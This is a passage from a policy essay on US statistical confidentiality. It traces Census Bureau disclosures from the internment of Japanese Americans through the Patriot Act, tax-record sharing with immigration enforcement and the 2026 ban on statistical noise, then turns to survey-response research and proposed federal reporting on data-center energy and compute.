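After the war, census officials drafted a history of the bureau's part in the removals but never published it. The bureau did not deny supplying the tables, but for decades it said it had never released names. In a 1988 pamphlet, it cited the confidentiality law and said that the War Department "could not obtain" names and addresses from the 1940 census. Section 1402 had removed that legal obstacle on March 27, 1942, so the explanation was wrong for any later date, whether or not the Army ever received any names.

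In March 2000, Seltzer and Anderson presented a paper on the bureau's role in the removals. That month Prewitt, then the director, acknowledged that senior staff had "proactively cooperated with the internment" and that the bureau had not been open about it. He said some of its publications could leave the impression that it had protected Japanese Americans' civil rights, and he joined in the government's apology for the internment. He thought the bureau should have the benefit of the doubt on whether it had released individual records, until someone proved that it had. He also said that proof of its innocence on that point would not excuse the harm the tables had done.

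The issue returned in 2004, when the public learned that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security tables on Arab Americans. Two years later Hermann Habermann, the deputy director, wrote that documents showed no violation of the census law's confidentiality provisions during the Second World War. That left open the main question of whether the bureau had released names, because section 1402 allowed it to do so without violating the law.

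Anderson and Seltzer searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk because requests under section 1402 had to go through the Secretary, and they found the Washington list there. The Census Bureau had no record of the release, but copies of its memos in the clerk's files bore Capt's initials. They presented their findings on March 30, 2007. Prewitt called the evidence convincing and said the bureau could no longer maintain that it had released no individual records. Anderson and Seltzer asked the bureau to disavow its earlier denials.

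Christa Jones, speaking for the bureau, said that the wartime releases had been legal and that "the law is very different today". Since the war, Congress has protected companies' file copies and removed most of the director's power to release individual records, and the bureau has become much more careful about small-area tables. These changes are only partly reassuring, because the central rule, which limits the use of answers to statistical purposes, was already in the 1929 law. It did not protect the 79 people in Washington in 1943 because Congress had suspended it, and nothing in Title 13 would prevent Congress from suspending it again.

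The most explicit official admission of wartime disclosures appeared in a footnote in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (Kincannon, 2009), a reply to their history of business data. Kincannon, who directed the bureau from 2002 to 2008, objected to their suggestion that officials might have deliberately hidden evidence of past disclosures. He argued that the archives were disorganized and that much of the wartime material came from files that Philip Hauser, a former deputy director, had collected. As proof that nobody had hidden the evidence, he cited two documents of December 4, 1942, in the bureau's own archives that listed releases of individual records, "both demographic and economic".

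Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Rejoinder*, welcomed this as the first clear statement by a senior bureau official that such records existed. They added that the documents listed many releases of company data beyond their nine episodes, and denied having alleged an organized cover-up. Kincannon had a point about the company data, since the historians' best example of deliberate silence was Peyton Stapp's memo about the Bureau of Mines in 1958, which did not concern the wartime census. His defense is less convincing on the data about Japanese Americans. Disorganized files might explain why the bureau did not know about the list of names, but not why it was so confident that no such list existed.

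Historians still don't know whether the Army used names from the census in the West Coast removals, though there are reasons to suspect that it did. At the January 1942 meeting Capt said that if the defense authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, "I would give them further means of checking individuals". Two months later section 1402 gave the bureau the legal power to provide such names, and both the press and a senator had expected the bureau to use it that way. But the files behind the 2007 findings contain no sign that anyone requested or received names of Japanese Americans outside the Washington area, and Anderson and Seltzer had earlier published some evidence against such a use.

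Kincannon's two documents might help answer the question, because they cover work from December 1941 through November 1942, the period of the removals. In his footnote, Kincannon does not say whose personal records the bureau released, who received them or when. If the bureau gave any of these records to another agency before March 27, 1942, the release was probably illegal.

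## Pressure on the guarantees since 2001

Congress has not suspended Title 13 since the wartime exception lapsed in 1947. But the attacks of September 11, 2001, renewed investigators' interest in statistical records, and since 2025 the Trump administration has pressed agencies to pool their data. There is no confirmed case from either episode of an enforcement agency using an identifiable Title 13 or CIPSEA record against a respondent. This is only modestly reassuring, because the 1943 list of Japanese Americans in Washington took 64 years to come to light.

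The promise can fail through a breach, in which someone unlawfully discloses or misuses a record. It can also fail if Congress or a department weakens the safeguards around the records before anyone opens a file, or if respondents lose trust in the promise even though officials are fully complying with it.

### Education records and the Patriot Act

The clearest defeat for statistical confidentiality came 45 days after the September 11 attacks, when President Bush signed the Patriot Act, a broad anti-terrorism law, on October 26, 2001. Section 508 opened individual survey answers held by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the Education Department's statistical agency, to terrorism investigations. A 1994 law had protected those answers.

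Under the U.S. Code (2010), the power applies "notwithstanding" the usual confidentiality rules. The Attorney General, or a designated official no lower than an Assistant Attorney General, can ask a court, without the other side present, for an order covering identifiable records that are relevant to a terrorism investigation or prosecution. The Code then allows investigators to keep the records, share them and use them as evidence at trial. An order can cover any of these records the agency holds, including answers people gave when the law still protected them.

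Section 508 was narrower than the wartime exception because it covered one agency and one kind of crime and required a court order. But the power has lasted longer, because when Congress repealed section 508 in 2002, the year it passed CIPSEA, it wrote a similar power into the agency's permanent law.

Seltzer and Anderson reconstructed how quickly this happened in *NCES and the Patriot Act*. By September 17, the government's statistical policy office was already trying to stop or limit the proposal. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft three days later. The first House bill left the provision out, but Senate leaders included it in theirs on October 11, the day after the heads of the statistical agencies got a briefing. The White House budget office commented on both bills without mentioning statistical confidentiality. By contrast, the campaign to open census records that preceded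 the wartime exception had taken more than two years.

The agency was slow to tell respondents about section 508. Seltzer and Anderson complained to it in December 2001 about misleading statements on its website, and staff replied that they were still working on new language. In January 2002, one survey began warning people that the government might use their answers "to investigate or prosecute acts of terrorism", after the National Center for Health Statistics, a partner in the survey, asked for the warning. In March, Seltzer and Anderson found that other surveys with outdated assurances were still going through clearance. The agency's website first mentioned section 508 on April 12, more than five months after it became law.

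In the first eight months of section 508, through June 25, 2002, the agency received no requests under it. The section had weakened the promise of confidentiality, but no one has shown that it harmed a particular respondent in that period. Separately, the agency gave respondents outdated assurances, which it could have avoided by changing its forms.

The budget office did better the next time, in June 2002, when it endorsed the goals of a bill on sharing homeland security information but raised concerns about statistical confidentiality. Having two months to read the bill probably helped.

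### The 2010 opinion on census records

Another part of the Patriot Act, section 215, was less explicit. It let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things" needed in certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. Completed census forms are tangible things, so the Commerce Department asked whether the act could force it to hand over census records. In *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it could not.

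The FBI, which had pushed hard for census records under Hoover, agreed with the Commerce Department this time. The Justice Department's National Security Division disagreed, arguing that a court could order disclosure under section 215 and citing a clause that gave the act's provisions "maximum effect". The office replied that this clause applied only to provisions a court had found invalid or unenforceable.

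The office conceded that section 215, read literally, could cover census records. But it presumed that Congress would not cut back census confidentiality without making its intention very clear. The Acting Attorney General had taken this view in 1944, when he advised that the national archivist could not open census records under a law that repealed "all" inconsistent statutes. In 1999 the office had decided that a law promoting the exchange of immigration information left section 9 intact. Section 508 strengthened the argument by showing that Congress knew how to override a confidentiality rule when it wanted to.

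The business precedents in the opinion offer companies some reassurance. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1958), a federal court refused to order the Commerce Department to give census reports to the Justice Department without clear authorization from Congress. In 1980 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Federal Reports Act, which antitrust investigators used to reach the oil companies' files, did not override a specific promise of confidentiality for vehicle safety reports. It reached this conclusion partly because firms might fear disclosure to regulators even more than to competitors.

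The bar held, but the office's conclusion covered only census information in the Commerce Department's possession. The office did not consider copies that respondents keep or information that investigators might intercept, and it left open whether section 215 could override other confidentiality laws. EIA could not simply have cited the opinion to protect a CIPSEA survey, because EIA lacked the Census Bureau's sixty years of precedent.

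An opinion from this office is also easier to change than a statute, since a later administration can withdraw it. During the dispute over a citizenship question for the 2020 census, a member of Congress asked the Justice Department whether it still stood by the 2010 opinion. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* described an internal email about how to answer, which came out in a lawsuit. In it, an aide advised saying little in case the issue came up again. The email shows officials avoiding a commitment, but not that anyone was preparing to reverse the opinion.

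The government also kept the reasoning secret for years. A March 2010 letter to Congress gave the conclusion, according to emptywheel's *Why Did ODNI Fight So Hard to Hide the Census Opinion?*, but the Justice Department released the opinion itself only after a four-year lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The secrecy was odd because the opinion would have reassured respondents.

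### The Arab American tables

While lawyers debated access to individual records, the Census Bureau lawfully supplied tables. In August 2002 it gave the Customs Service a list of cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry. In December 2003 it sent a much more detailed file, arranged by ZIP code, to the Customs Service's successor in the new Department of Homeland Security. *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*, by the privacy group EPIC, describes the file as more than a thousand pages long, with separate counts for Egyptian, Iraqi, Lebanese, Palestinian and other ancestries. EPIC obtained the documents through a public-records request and published them in July 2004.

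The bureau did not ask what the file was for until April 2004, four months after sending it. A customs official replied that the figures would help choose the languages for airport signs about reporting currency. El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, asked why that would require data by ZIP code or data on cities without airports. They also noted that 98% of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. This second objection is weaker because signs at international airports are partly for foreign visitors, although a count of American residents would reveal little about visitors' languages.

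The bureau had a good legal defense because the tables did not identify anyone. Kincannon, then its director, also pointed out that the customs employee could have made them with the bureau's public website. His deputy, Habermann, said that the bureau was "required to provide information to other federal agencies". That is doubtful for custom tables, since section 8 of Title 13 permits the Secretary of Commerce to produce them but does not generally require him to.

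El-Badry and Swanson accepted that the bureau had done nothing illegal but called the episode a breach of trust. More than 20 civil liberties groups demanded a fuller explanation from the Department of Homeland Security. The bureau then required an associate director to approve any custom table on a "sensitive population" for a law enforcement or intelligence agency, according to American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release*. The policy still allowed such tables with that approval, although El-Badry and Swanson describe it as a promise to stop supplying them. The bureau also appointed a privacy officer in March 2005, and the customs agency changed its policy on requesting sensitive data.

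El-Badry and Swanson thought these measures were too weak because the bureau would still be open to political pressure. They wanted Congress to take the bureau out of the executive branch and put it under a nonpolitical board, on the model of the Federal Reserve.

The 2004 approval rule was designed to protect people. If BIS ordered a custom table of AI chips by ZIP code, data center operators would be unlikely to count as a sensitive population, so the rule would add little protection beyond the ban on identifying an establishment.

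### Information silos and tax records

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, on "eliminating information silos". The order directed agency heads to give designated federal officials prompt access to unclassified records and to make it easier for agencies to share and combine them. Its stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse, which is a reasonable use of records about payments and benefits.

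The order applied only as far as the law allowed, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so it gave nobody a right to open Title 13 or CIPSEA records. Its effect on agency guidance probably matters more. Agencies had to rescind guidance that hindered sharing, and a statistician who refuses a request from another office often relies on guidance as well as the law.

Critics doubt that agencies will use pooled records only to find fraud. CREW (2026), a government watchdog group, objected to "persistent efforts to collect sensitive information on legal status", which it linked to plans for a national voter database. CREW also noted that the Census Bureau had lost nearly a fifth of its staff. That loss could make it harder to check who opens confidential files.

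Tax records have already faced a similar test. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential but has many exceptions. The Congressional Research Service explains that one exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) send tax information to the Census Bureau for statistical work, which fits functional separation. Another lets the IRS give certain information to an agency investigating a non-tax crime, if the agency requests it in writing and supplies the taxpayer's name and address.

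In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use the criminal exception to look for immigrants who had stayed after a final order of removal. The administration described this as ordinary cooperation in criminal cases. Immigrants' groups replied that the real purpose was deportation, which is a civil matter, and that the government had long encouraged people without legal status to file returns on the understanding that the IRS would keep the returns private.

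In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich of the federal district court in Washington refused to block the agreement, ruling that its terms followed the statute. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000 of them. In November another judge of the same court, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the sharing. She found that the IRS had not met the statute's conditions, partly because it had not confirmed that ICE already had a proper address for each person. An appeals court upheld Friedrich's decision in February 2026.

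These rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Friedrich considered what the agreement allowed, while Kollar-Kotelly considered what the IRS had done under it. On her findings, the IRS breached a confidentiality statute, though not a statistical one, in the most serious of the recent episodes. The episode also shows how an exception works in practice. Section 6103 set fairly strict conditions, but the IRS had to apply them to more than a million names at once, and the court intervened after the IRS had disclosed the addresses.

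Neither Title 13 nor CIPSEA has an exception for criminal investigations, so ICE could not have made the same request to the Census Bureau or EIA. If Congress created such an exception for compute data, perhaps limited to smuggling, a company would have to judge how carefully officials would apply it to a bulk request from BIS.

### The ban on statistical noise

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against adding noise affects only published statistics. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), calls any use of noise "inconsistent with the Department's policies". It permits suppression, the withholding of particular figures, only as a last resort, when using coarser categories would break the law or badly damage a product's accuracy or usefulness. Under its saving clause, the policy may not conflict with any statute.

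The order gave no reason for the change beyond a general aim of accurate and objective information, as the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) pointed out. In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gave as a reason that noise had led to concerns that the figures were less accurate and less trustworthy. This explanation has some merit. Alabama had sued over the bureau's noise method in 2021, and people who draw voting districts have an interest in exact counts for small areas.

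The bureau had adopted the method because its older one, swapping records between similar households, did not adequately protect people's identities. In internal tests, staff found that they could reidentify more than 52 million people from the 2010 census, which had relied on swapping, by linking census data to commercial files, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The new order also bans swapping, and in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data, or both.

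Accounts of the likely losses differ. Bureau leaders answered questions at a statistics conference in Boston on August 2. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), citing notes shared by attendees, reported that officials confirmed the bureau would pull entire data sets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reported from the same session that the bureau was not discontinuing any products. Both could be right if the bureau continues every survey but stops releasing some of the files. The officials denied any political motive. Critics were unconvinced, partly because the department had put the order into effect immediately, without public comment.

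Business statistics will probably suffer less than population statistics. The Census Bureau says that it protects most of its economic indicators by suppression and that the order won't affect them. The exceptions include County Business Patterns, which counts establishments and jobs by county and industry and has long relied on added noise. Figures on data centers would appear in this kind of table.

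None of this is a breach. Whether it weakens confidentiality depends on how much detail the bureau gives up. The first real evidence for the census will come from a trial release planned for mid-2027. The order also requires the bureau's director to review the applicable law with the department's lawyers before every release.

### Noncitizens and the 2030 census

On September 10, 2026, the bureau published *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, a proposed rule for the next census. The rule would exclude unauthorized immigrants and other noncitizens without green cards from the counts used to divide House seats among the states. It would also end the questions on race and ethnicity. The bureau invited comments on asking everyone about their legal status.

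The administration argues that the Constitution's "whole number of persons" in each state does not include people who lack "sufficient tie and allegiance" to the country, Roll Call (2026) reported. It also cites efficiency as a goal. Florida's Attorney General had petitioned for a similar rule, arguing that the bureau already has authority to ask about immigration status. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, responds that every census since 1790 has counted people where they live, whatever their citizenship. William Frey, a demographer who has advised the bureau, told Axios that the administration wants "their own definition of who are real Americans" (*Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, 2026).

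That argument is about representation, and the courts may well have to settle it. The effect on confidentiality is less direct. Section 9 would protect answers about legal status just as it protects answers about age, so ICE could not lawfully see them. But the bureau would then hold a file covering nearly every household in the country that ICE would very much like to have. The 2020 census answers would have been less useful to ICE because the Supreme Court blocked the citizenship question. Still, answers that seem harmless when collected can become useful to enforcers later, as the ages in the 1910 census did when draft boards wanted them.

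Many respondents will decide whether to answer without studying section 9. They will have heard about the tax records, and some will assume the census works the same way. The bureau would lose their trust without having breached confidentiality, and it could do little except repeat the promise.

The proposal also depends on records from other agencies. It would define a person's usual residence as a place "consistent with, and evidenced by, their tax records", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Officially Moves to Reshape National Political Power*, and the bureau might use data-sharing agreements to determine who has legal status. CREW asked the Department of Homeland Security for its agreements with the bureau, and the department replied that it could not identify any, which doesn't prove that none exist. An agreement that only brought immigration records into the bureau would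 be consistent with functional separation. But section 9 would be a legal obstacle if the bureau had to send Homeland Security names or addresses from census forms to find the matching records.

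## Whether confidentiality promises change what people and firms report

The case for a statistical firewall depends on the claim that respondents answer more fully and truthfully when they believe nobody will use their answers against them. When Congress re-enacted CIPSEA, it endorsed this claim in findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection*, which say that declining trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete, and that their quality depends on "the willingness of businesses to respond". But Congress cited no evidence for this in the findings, and researchers who have tested the claim on households have mostly found small effects.

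### Changing the wording of the promise

Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled earlier experiments to test whether stronger assurances of confidentiality improve survey response. They found no general effect. Stronger assurances improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive, and this result held under a variety of controls.

A test with census questions had a similar result. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent the questions from the 1990 census short form to a national sample of 30,000 households. Some households received one confidentiality assurance and some another, but this had no significant effect on how many returned the form. Telling people the law required them to answer raised the completion rate, even when the notice appeared only on the envelope.

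Ruggles and Magnuson (2023), in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, find little evidence that strong guarantees raise response rates. They add that assurances can make people more worried and less likely to answer. That could well happen when a promise alerts someone to a danger they hadn't thought of. But they give too little weight to the 1995 result on sensitive questions, which are the ones that matter for a firewall.

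Confidentiality promises may do more to get individual questions answered than to get people to take part. In an experiment with a sensitive interview, Eleanor Singer, who also worked on the two 1990s studies, promised one group absolute confidentiality. That group skipped fewer of the questions that respondents most often left unanswered, all of which were about their own behavior. The promise had no large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers.

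In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues studied the risk of disclosure separately from the harm it might do. In 2008 they mailed surveys about sex, money, work or leisure to 8,000 people across the United States. Some cover letters put the chance that someone would connect the recipient's name with the answers at one in ten, others put it at one in a million, and the rest did not mention it. Half of the letters that gave a risk also listed possible consequences, such as an insurer charging more for health coverage.

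The size of the risk alone made no significant difference, but listing harms significantly cut the return rate, from about 31% to 26% across both levels of risk. When the letter gave a one-in-ten risk, 31.9% of people returned the form if the letter listed no harms, and 24.0% if it listed some. People who returned the form skipped about as many questions whichever letter they had received.

Ordinary survey forms do not list the ways an answer could hurt the respondent, which may be why households think so little about the risk. A large company has lawyers whose job is to identify such risks. If Dry Fork's lawyers review a form on AI chips, they will tell the manager about export penalties whether or not the cover letter mentions them. The experiment's harm condition is therefore probably a better guide to corporate behavior than its averages.

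In all these experiments, researchers changed what respondents read but left their legal protection in place, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen if the government openly began using survey answers in prosecutions.

### Fear of how the government will use the answers

Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper (1993) found in *The Impact of Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns on Survey Participation* that households concerned about confidentiality were less likely to mail back their 1990 census forms. A later study by Singer and others found that people who believed officials might misuse the 2000 census for law enforcement were also less likely to respond. Ruggles and Magnuson describe the effect in both years as very small.

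Ruggles and Magnuson also point out that privacy concern and census response have both fallen, whereas the theory predicts that response falls as concern rises. The share of households that answered the census without a visit from an enumerator fell from almost 80% in 1970 to 60.5% in 2020. The share of people who called the census an invasion of privacy fell from 23.6% in 1980 to 16.0% in 2010. They are probably right that privacy fears cannot explain the national decline in response, but a national average can hide a strong reaction in a small group.

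Before the 2020 census, many people said they worried about how their answers would be used. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Barriers, Attitudes, and Motivators Study Survey Report* describes a survey that about 17,500 adults answered in early 2018. According to the Council of Michigan Foundations, 28% were extremely or very concerned that the bureau would not keep their answers confidential, and 24% that it would share them with other agencies. About one in four feared that someone would use their answers against them.

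Meyers and Goerman (2018), in *Respondent Confidentiality Concerns in Multilingual Pretesting Studies*, looked for confidentiality concerns in 42 focus groups held in seven languages in 2017. Participants in 25 groups talked about not answering because of such concerns, and participants in 12 raised immigration raids or other law enforcement. In separate interviews, many Spanish speakers were reassured to read that the law forbids sharing answers with ICE. Some understood the sentence but did not believe it. The samples were too small to show how common any of this was.

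In the summer of 2019, the Census Bureau tested whether the citizenship question proposed for the 2020 census would affect how many people actually responded. It sent test forms to 480,000 addresses, half of them randomly chosen to get a form with the question. Title 13 protected the answers on both forms. The bureau's *2019 Census Test Report* gives response rates of 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

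Earlier studies had predicted much larger drops in response. Brown, Heggeness and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census*, compared how the same households had responded to two 2010 surveys, only one of which asked about citizenship. They estimated that the question would cut response by 8 percentage points in households that might include a noncitizen. Kissam and others surveyed people about what they would do and predicted a drop of 55 points among undocumented immigrants.

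Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, explained part of the discrepancy by linking the test addresses to government records. Response fell most in households where someone had an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the tax authorities issue to people who are not eligible for a Social Security number. Their response rate was 11% lower with the citizenship question, down about 3 percentage points from 27.5%. These households made up only 2.4% of the sample, so the national rate barely changed.

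The test may understate the effect, because the administration abandoned the question while the forms were still out. Census officials also warned that the public argument over the question might have influenced people, according to MPR News' *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019). Because both forms carried the same promise, the test cannot show how much the promise itself affected responses, but it does suggest that Title 13 failed to reassure some of the people with the most to lose.

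Trust in federal information has fallen since then. In a March 2026 survey of 1,030 adults by the polling firm SSRS (2026), 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in federal statistics, down from 27% a year earlier. In another poll, the share who trusted information from federal agencies a great deal or quite a bit fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026).

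In the same poll, AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in agencies' information fell from 72% to 41% in those two years, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. The confidentiality statutes did not change in that time, but the presidency did. These polls measure whether people believe what agencies publish, not whether they trust agencies to protect their answers, so they are a poor basis for predicting response rates. Still, if people's trust in the confidentiality promise depends on their trust in the current government, no statute can fully secure it.

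### Wrong answers

People can also protect themselves by giving incomplete answers. In the 2019 test, the citizenship question raised the rate at which people abandoned the online form by 53.6%. Brown and Heggeness also compared the number of people online respondents first counted in their household with the number they then described. The average gap was 36.3% larger when the form included the question. Both the abandonment rate and the gap were low without the question.

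Census staff had seen similar behavior in test interviews. Capps (2018) reported that in 2017 people gave false names or birth dates and left relatives off the form. Meyers and Goerman describe five Spanish speakers who tested the online census form in spring 2017. Two changed answers because they were worried about confidentiality, and one reported leaving out "like 4 or 5 people". None of the 37 people in similar interviews from 2014 to 2016 had changed an answer.

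Better evidence comes from the American Community Survey, which people must answer by law and whose answers Title 13 keeps confidential. Brown and colleagues compared the 2017 answers with administrative records. The survey answer about citizenship disagreed with the records for 0.4% of the people listed there as citizens and 39.7% of those listed as noncitizens.

Some of those answers were surely true, because the records can miss people who have become citizens. But careless answers and faulty matching do not seem to explain the gap. They should have made answers about noncitizens' ages almost as unreliable, yet those disagreed with the records only 6.4% of the time. Brown and colleagues thought fears about confidentiality were the best explanation. If they are right, neither a legal duty to answer nor a legal promise of secrecy was enough to get truthful answers about many of the people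 at risk.

### What companies did

None of these studies involved companies. The historical evidence on firms is more relevant but thin, and consists largely of statements by officials who had a stake in the outcome. The most useful item is the 1961 letter in which the census director, Richard Scammon, told the Antitrust Division that some of the largest companies had stopped supplying reports.

Scammon also saw "increased reluctance to supply data voluntarily", in a passage that Anderson and Seltzer quote. He gave no numbers and didn't name the companies, and he was trying to prevent a subpoena. But he was writing privately to another official, and the division could have asked him to prove that the reports were missing.

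The subpoenas reached only the copies in the companies' own files, so a company could have continued reporting to the bureau without keeping copies. If Scammon was right about the cause, some large companies instead stopped reporting altogether. They may have expected the government to seek the originals next, or their lawyers may have decided that a mostly voluntary form wasn't worth the trouble.

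Besides refusal, the letter pointed to delay, when a company answers only after its accountants and lawyers have finished with the form. Testifying to Congress in 1962, Scammon added unreliable answers. If the government could use answers to a company's disadvantage, he said, the bureau would get "as dubious a set of reports as the imagination of man can devise". He was making a prediction and reported no false returns. The prediction still carries some weight because the FTC staff who had wanted the census forms, on the other side of the dispute, apparently expected much the same of forms sent in the FTC's own name.

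### Why a duty to answer is not enough

The third effect is shading, or giving an answer that reveals less than the full truth. Shading includes outright lies, but a careful company seldom needs to lie. If asked how many AI chips it has, Dry Fork could count only those running on December 31, leave out a hall that is still being tested, or assume that the question excludes chips it leases. Shading can also raise a figure, for example if Dry Fork counted the chips it had shipped abroad.

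Making a survey mandatory helps most with refusals to respond. The agency knows which companies have not replied, so it can send reminders and, if the law allows, seek a fine. Households in Dillman's experiment responded to the mere mention of a legal duty, and a company with a compliance department would probably respond at least as strongly.

A legal duty to report does less to prevent delay. The agency can set a deadline, but companies can ask for extensions or send rough estimates that they correct months later. The duty may also slow some companies, since they are more likely to have lawyers review a form before submitting it if it carries penalties.

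It does least to prevent shading, because the agency can catch a wrong figure only if it has some idea of the right one, which is what the survey is meant to find out. The agency can sometimes check an answer against electricity use or chip sales and ask the company to explain any conflict. But a prosecutor would presumably have to prove that the company lied, not just that it interpreted the question in its own favor.

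A duty to answer can even make shading more common. A company that would have left a voluntary form blank now has to enter a figure, and if it still fears how the government will use that figure, it will choose one that seems safe to report. The agency's statisticians could see a blank, but they probably can't tell that a figure is wrong.

### When one company is 40% of the total

In a population census, a minority of people can give false answers out of fear without much effect on the national count. The same behavior matters far more in a survey of compute. Suppose five operators have 1,000 megawatts of data-center capacity between them. The largest has 400 and the others have 150 each. If the largest reports only half of its capacity, the total will be 800 megawatts, which is 20% too low.

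The error in the total is the company's share multiplied by the fraction it leaves out, here 40% times 50%, or 20%. An operator with 1% of capacity could hide half of it and lower the total by only 0.5%. The accuracy of the statistics therefore depends heavily on whether the largest operator trusts the confidentiality promise, and a survey with a high response rate could still be badly wrong.

The next table compares shading with refusal and delay. It assumes that every operator grew by 25% over the past year, so the largest had 320 megawatts a year ago and about 360 six months ago. It also assumes that the other four operators answer promptly and truthfully.

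| What the largest operator does | Figure the agency uses for it | National total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully | 400 | 1,000 | None |
| Refuses, and the agency substitutes the average of the other four | 150 | 750 | 25% too low |
| Refuses, and the agency reuses last year's answer | 320 | 920 | 8% too low |
| Delays, and the agency uses a figure from six months ago | 360 | 960 | 4% too low |
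| Reports half its capacity | 200 | 800 | 20% too low |

Refusal can do more damage than shading if the agency replaces the missing figure with a poor estimate. But the agency knows when a figure is missing, so it can look for a better substitute, warn readers or hold back the total. It would not know that a figure had been shaded, so it would publish the 800 megawatts without warning. The true total a year earlier was also 800, so an official planning for new power plants would conclude that capacity had not grown, when it had grown by a quarter.

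## Data-center and compute reporting under current law

The federal government does not yet run a national survey of compute. The closest is Form EIA-872, which EIA proposed on November 27, 2026, but it mainly covers electricity. Most of the other data collections that Congress, grid operators and export-control officials have set up or proposed are meant to inform decisions about particular sites, so promising to use the data exclusively for statistical purposes would defeat their purpose.

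### Form EIA-872

EIA's new Data Center Energy Consumption Survey would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity (the power its computing equipment is designed to draw) of at least 1 megawatt. Dry Fork's site uses about 2 kilowatts for each of its 30,000 chips, including cooling, so a room with 500 or 600 similar chips would be close to the threshold.

The definition is broad. 商傳媒 reports that it covers separate buildings and clearly marked-off areas that house servers, storage and network equipment, along with their backup power and cooling. It also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. An insurance company with a large server floor might therefore have to file, even if it has never trained an AI model.

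Voltgrid News took the main figures from EIA's Federal Register notice. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year and estimates that they will spend a total of 12,200 hours on the form, or about 8.7 hours each. At $94.94 an hour, the total cost is $1,158,268 a year, or about $827 per respondent. The largest operators will probably spend more than the average if their lawyers review every line.

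EIA plans to start collecting data in 2027, covering the previous year. It would ask how much energy each site uses and which features of its buildings and operations affect that use, then publish national statistics from the answers. A planner in northern Virginia would also want regional figures, but those would be harder to publish without identifying an operator. EIA is taking public comments until January 26, 2027, and OMB must then approve EIA's form.

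The notice provides for publication only in aggregate under CIPSEA. For a company worried about enforcement, the reference to CIPSEA matters more than the promise of aggregation, because an agency that publishes only totals could still give individual forms to BIS. If the final form carries the usual CIPSEA pledge, BIS could not obtain Dry Fork's answer from EIA without the company's consent.

People outside EIA might also see the answers. EIA has separately proposed paperwork for security agreements with outsiders who use its confidential microdata for "evidence building", meaning research to inform policy. Researchers working as EIA's agents could also use the data only for statistical purposes.

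According to Voltgrid News, the notice does not specify whether companies must answer. It also does not list the questions, so companies can't yet tell whether EIA will ask about chips as well as electricity.

### The pilots and the senators' letter

The pilot studies that EIA began on March 25, 2026, are the best guide to the questions. EIA identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area around northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in the DC area. It asked each company to report on at least one data center, which is enough to test a questionnaire but not to produce a reliable total.

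One of the topics was "server metrics". In an April 9 letter, EIA (2026) added power generated on site and Power Usage Effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. If Dry Fork draws 60 megawatts and has a ratio of 1.2, 50 megawatts reach the equipment. EIA did not define "server metrics" in the letter. A count of servers by type would help an analyst estimate compute, but the analyst would also need to know which chips the servers contain and how heavily they are used.

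EIA ran the pilots under a general OMB approval that requires participation to be voluntary. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that the data would not be official statistics, although EIA could use them in research reports and publications. He planned a second round covering at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30. Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November.

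On the day the pilots began, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to Abbey to ask for a mandatory annual survey. In the letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they noted that seven technology companies had signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" on March 4. The companies had promised to supply or pay for the new generation their data centers need, and to pay for the necessary improvements to power delivery. The senators wanted annual reports "to ensure adherence to these commitments" and to help with grid planning.

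They asked for a lot of detail:

- hourly, annual and peak electricity use
- the rates companies pay, and their deposits and upfront payments
- how far companies can cut their demand when power is short
- how much energy AI servers use compared with ordinary cloud computing
- the cost of grid upgrades, and which customers pay for them

EIA could collect all of this under a statistical pledge, but only to describe the companies as a group. Suppose the seven signers had promised a total of 10,000 megawatts of new generation, and the survey showed they had provided 8,000. EIA might be able to publish the shortfall, but nobody could lawfully use the forms to find out whether one company had missed its target by a lot or all seven had missed by a little.

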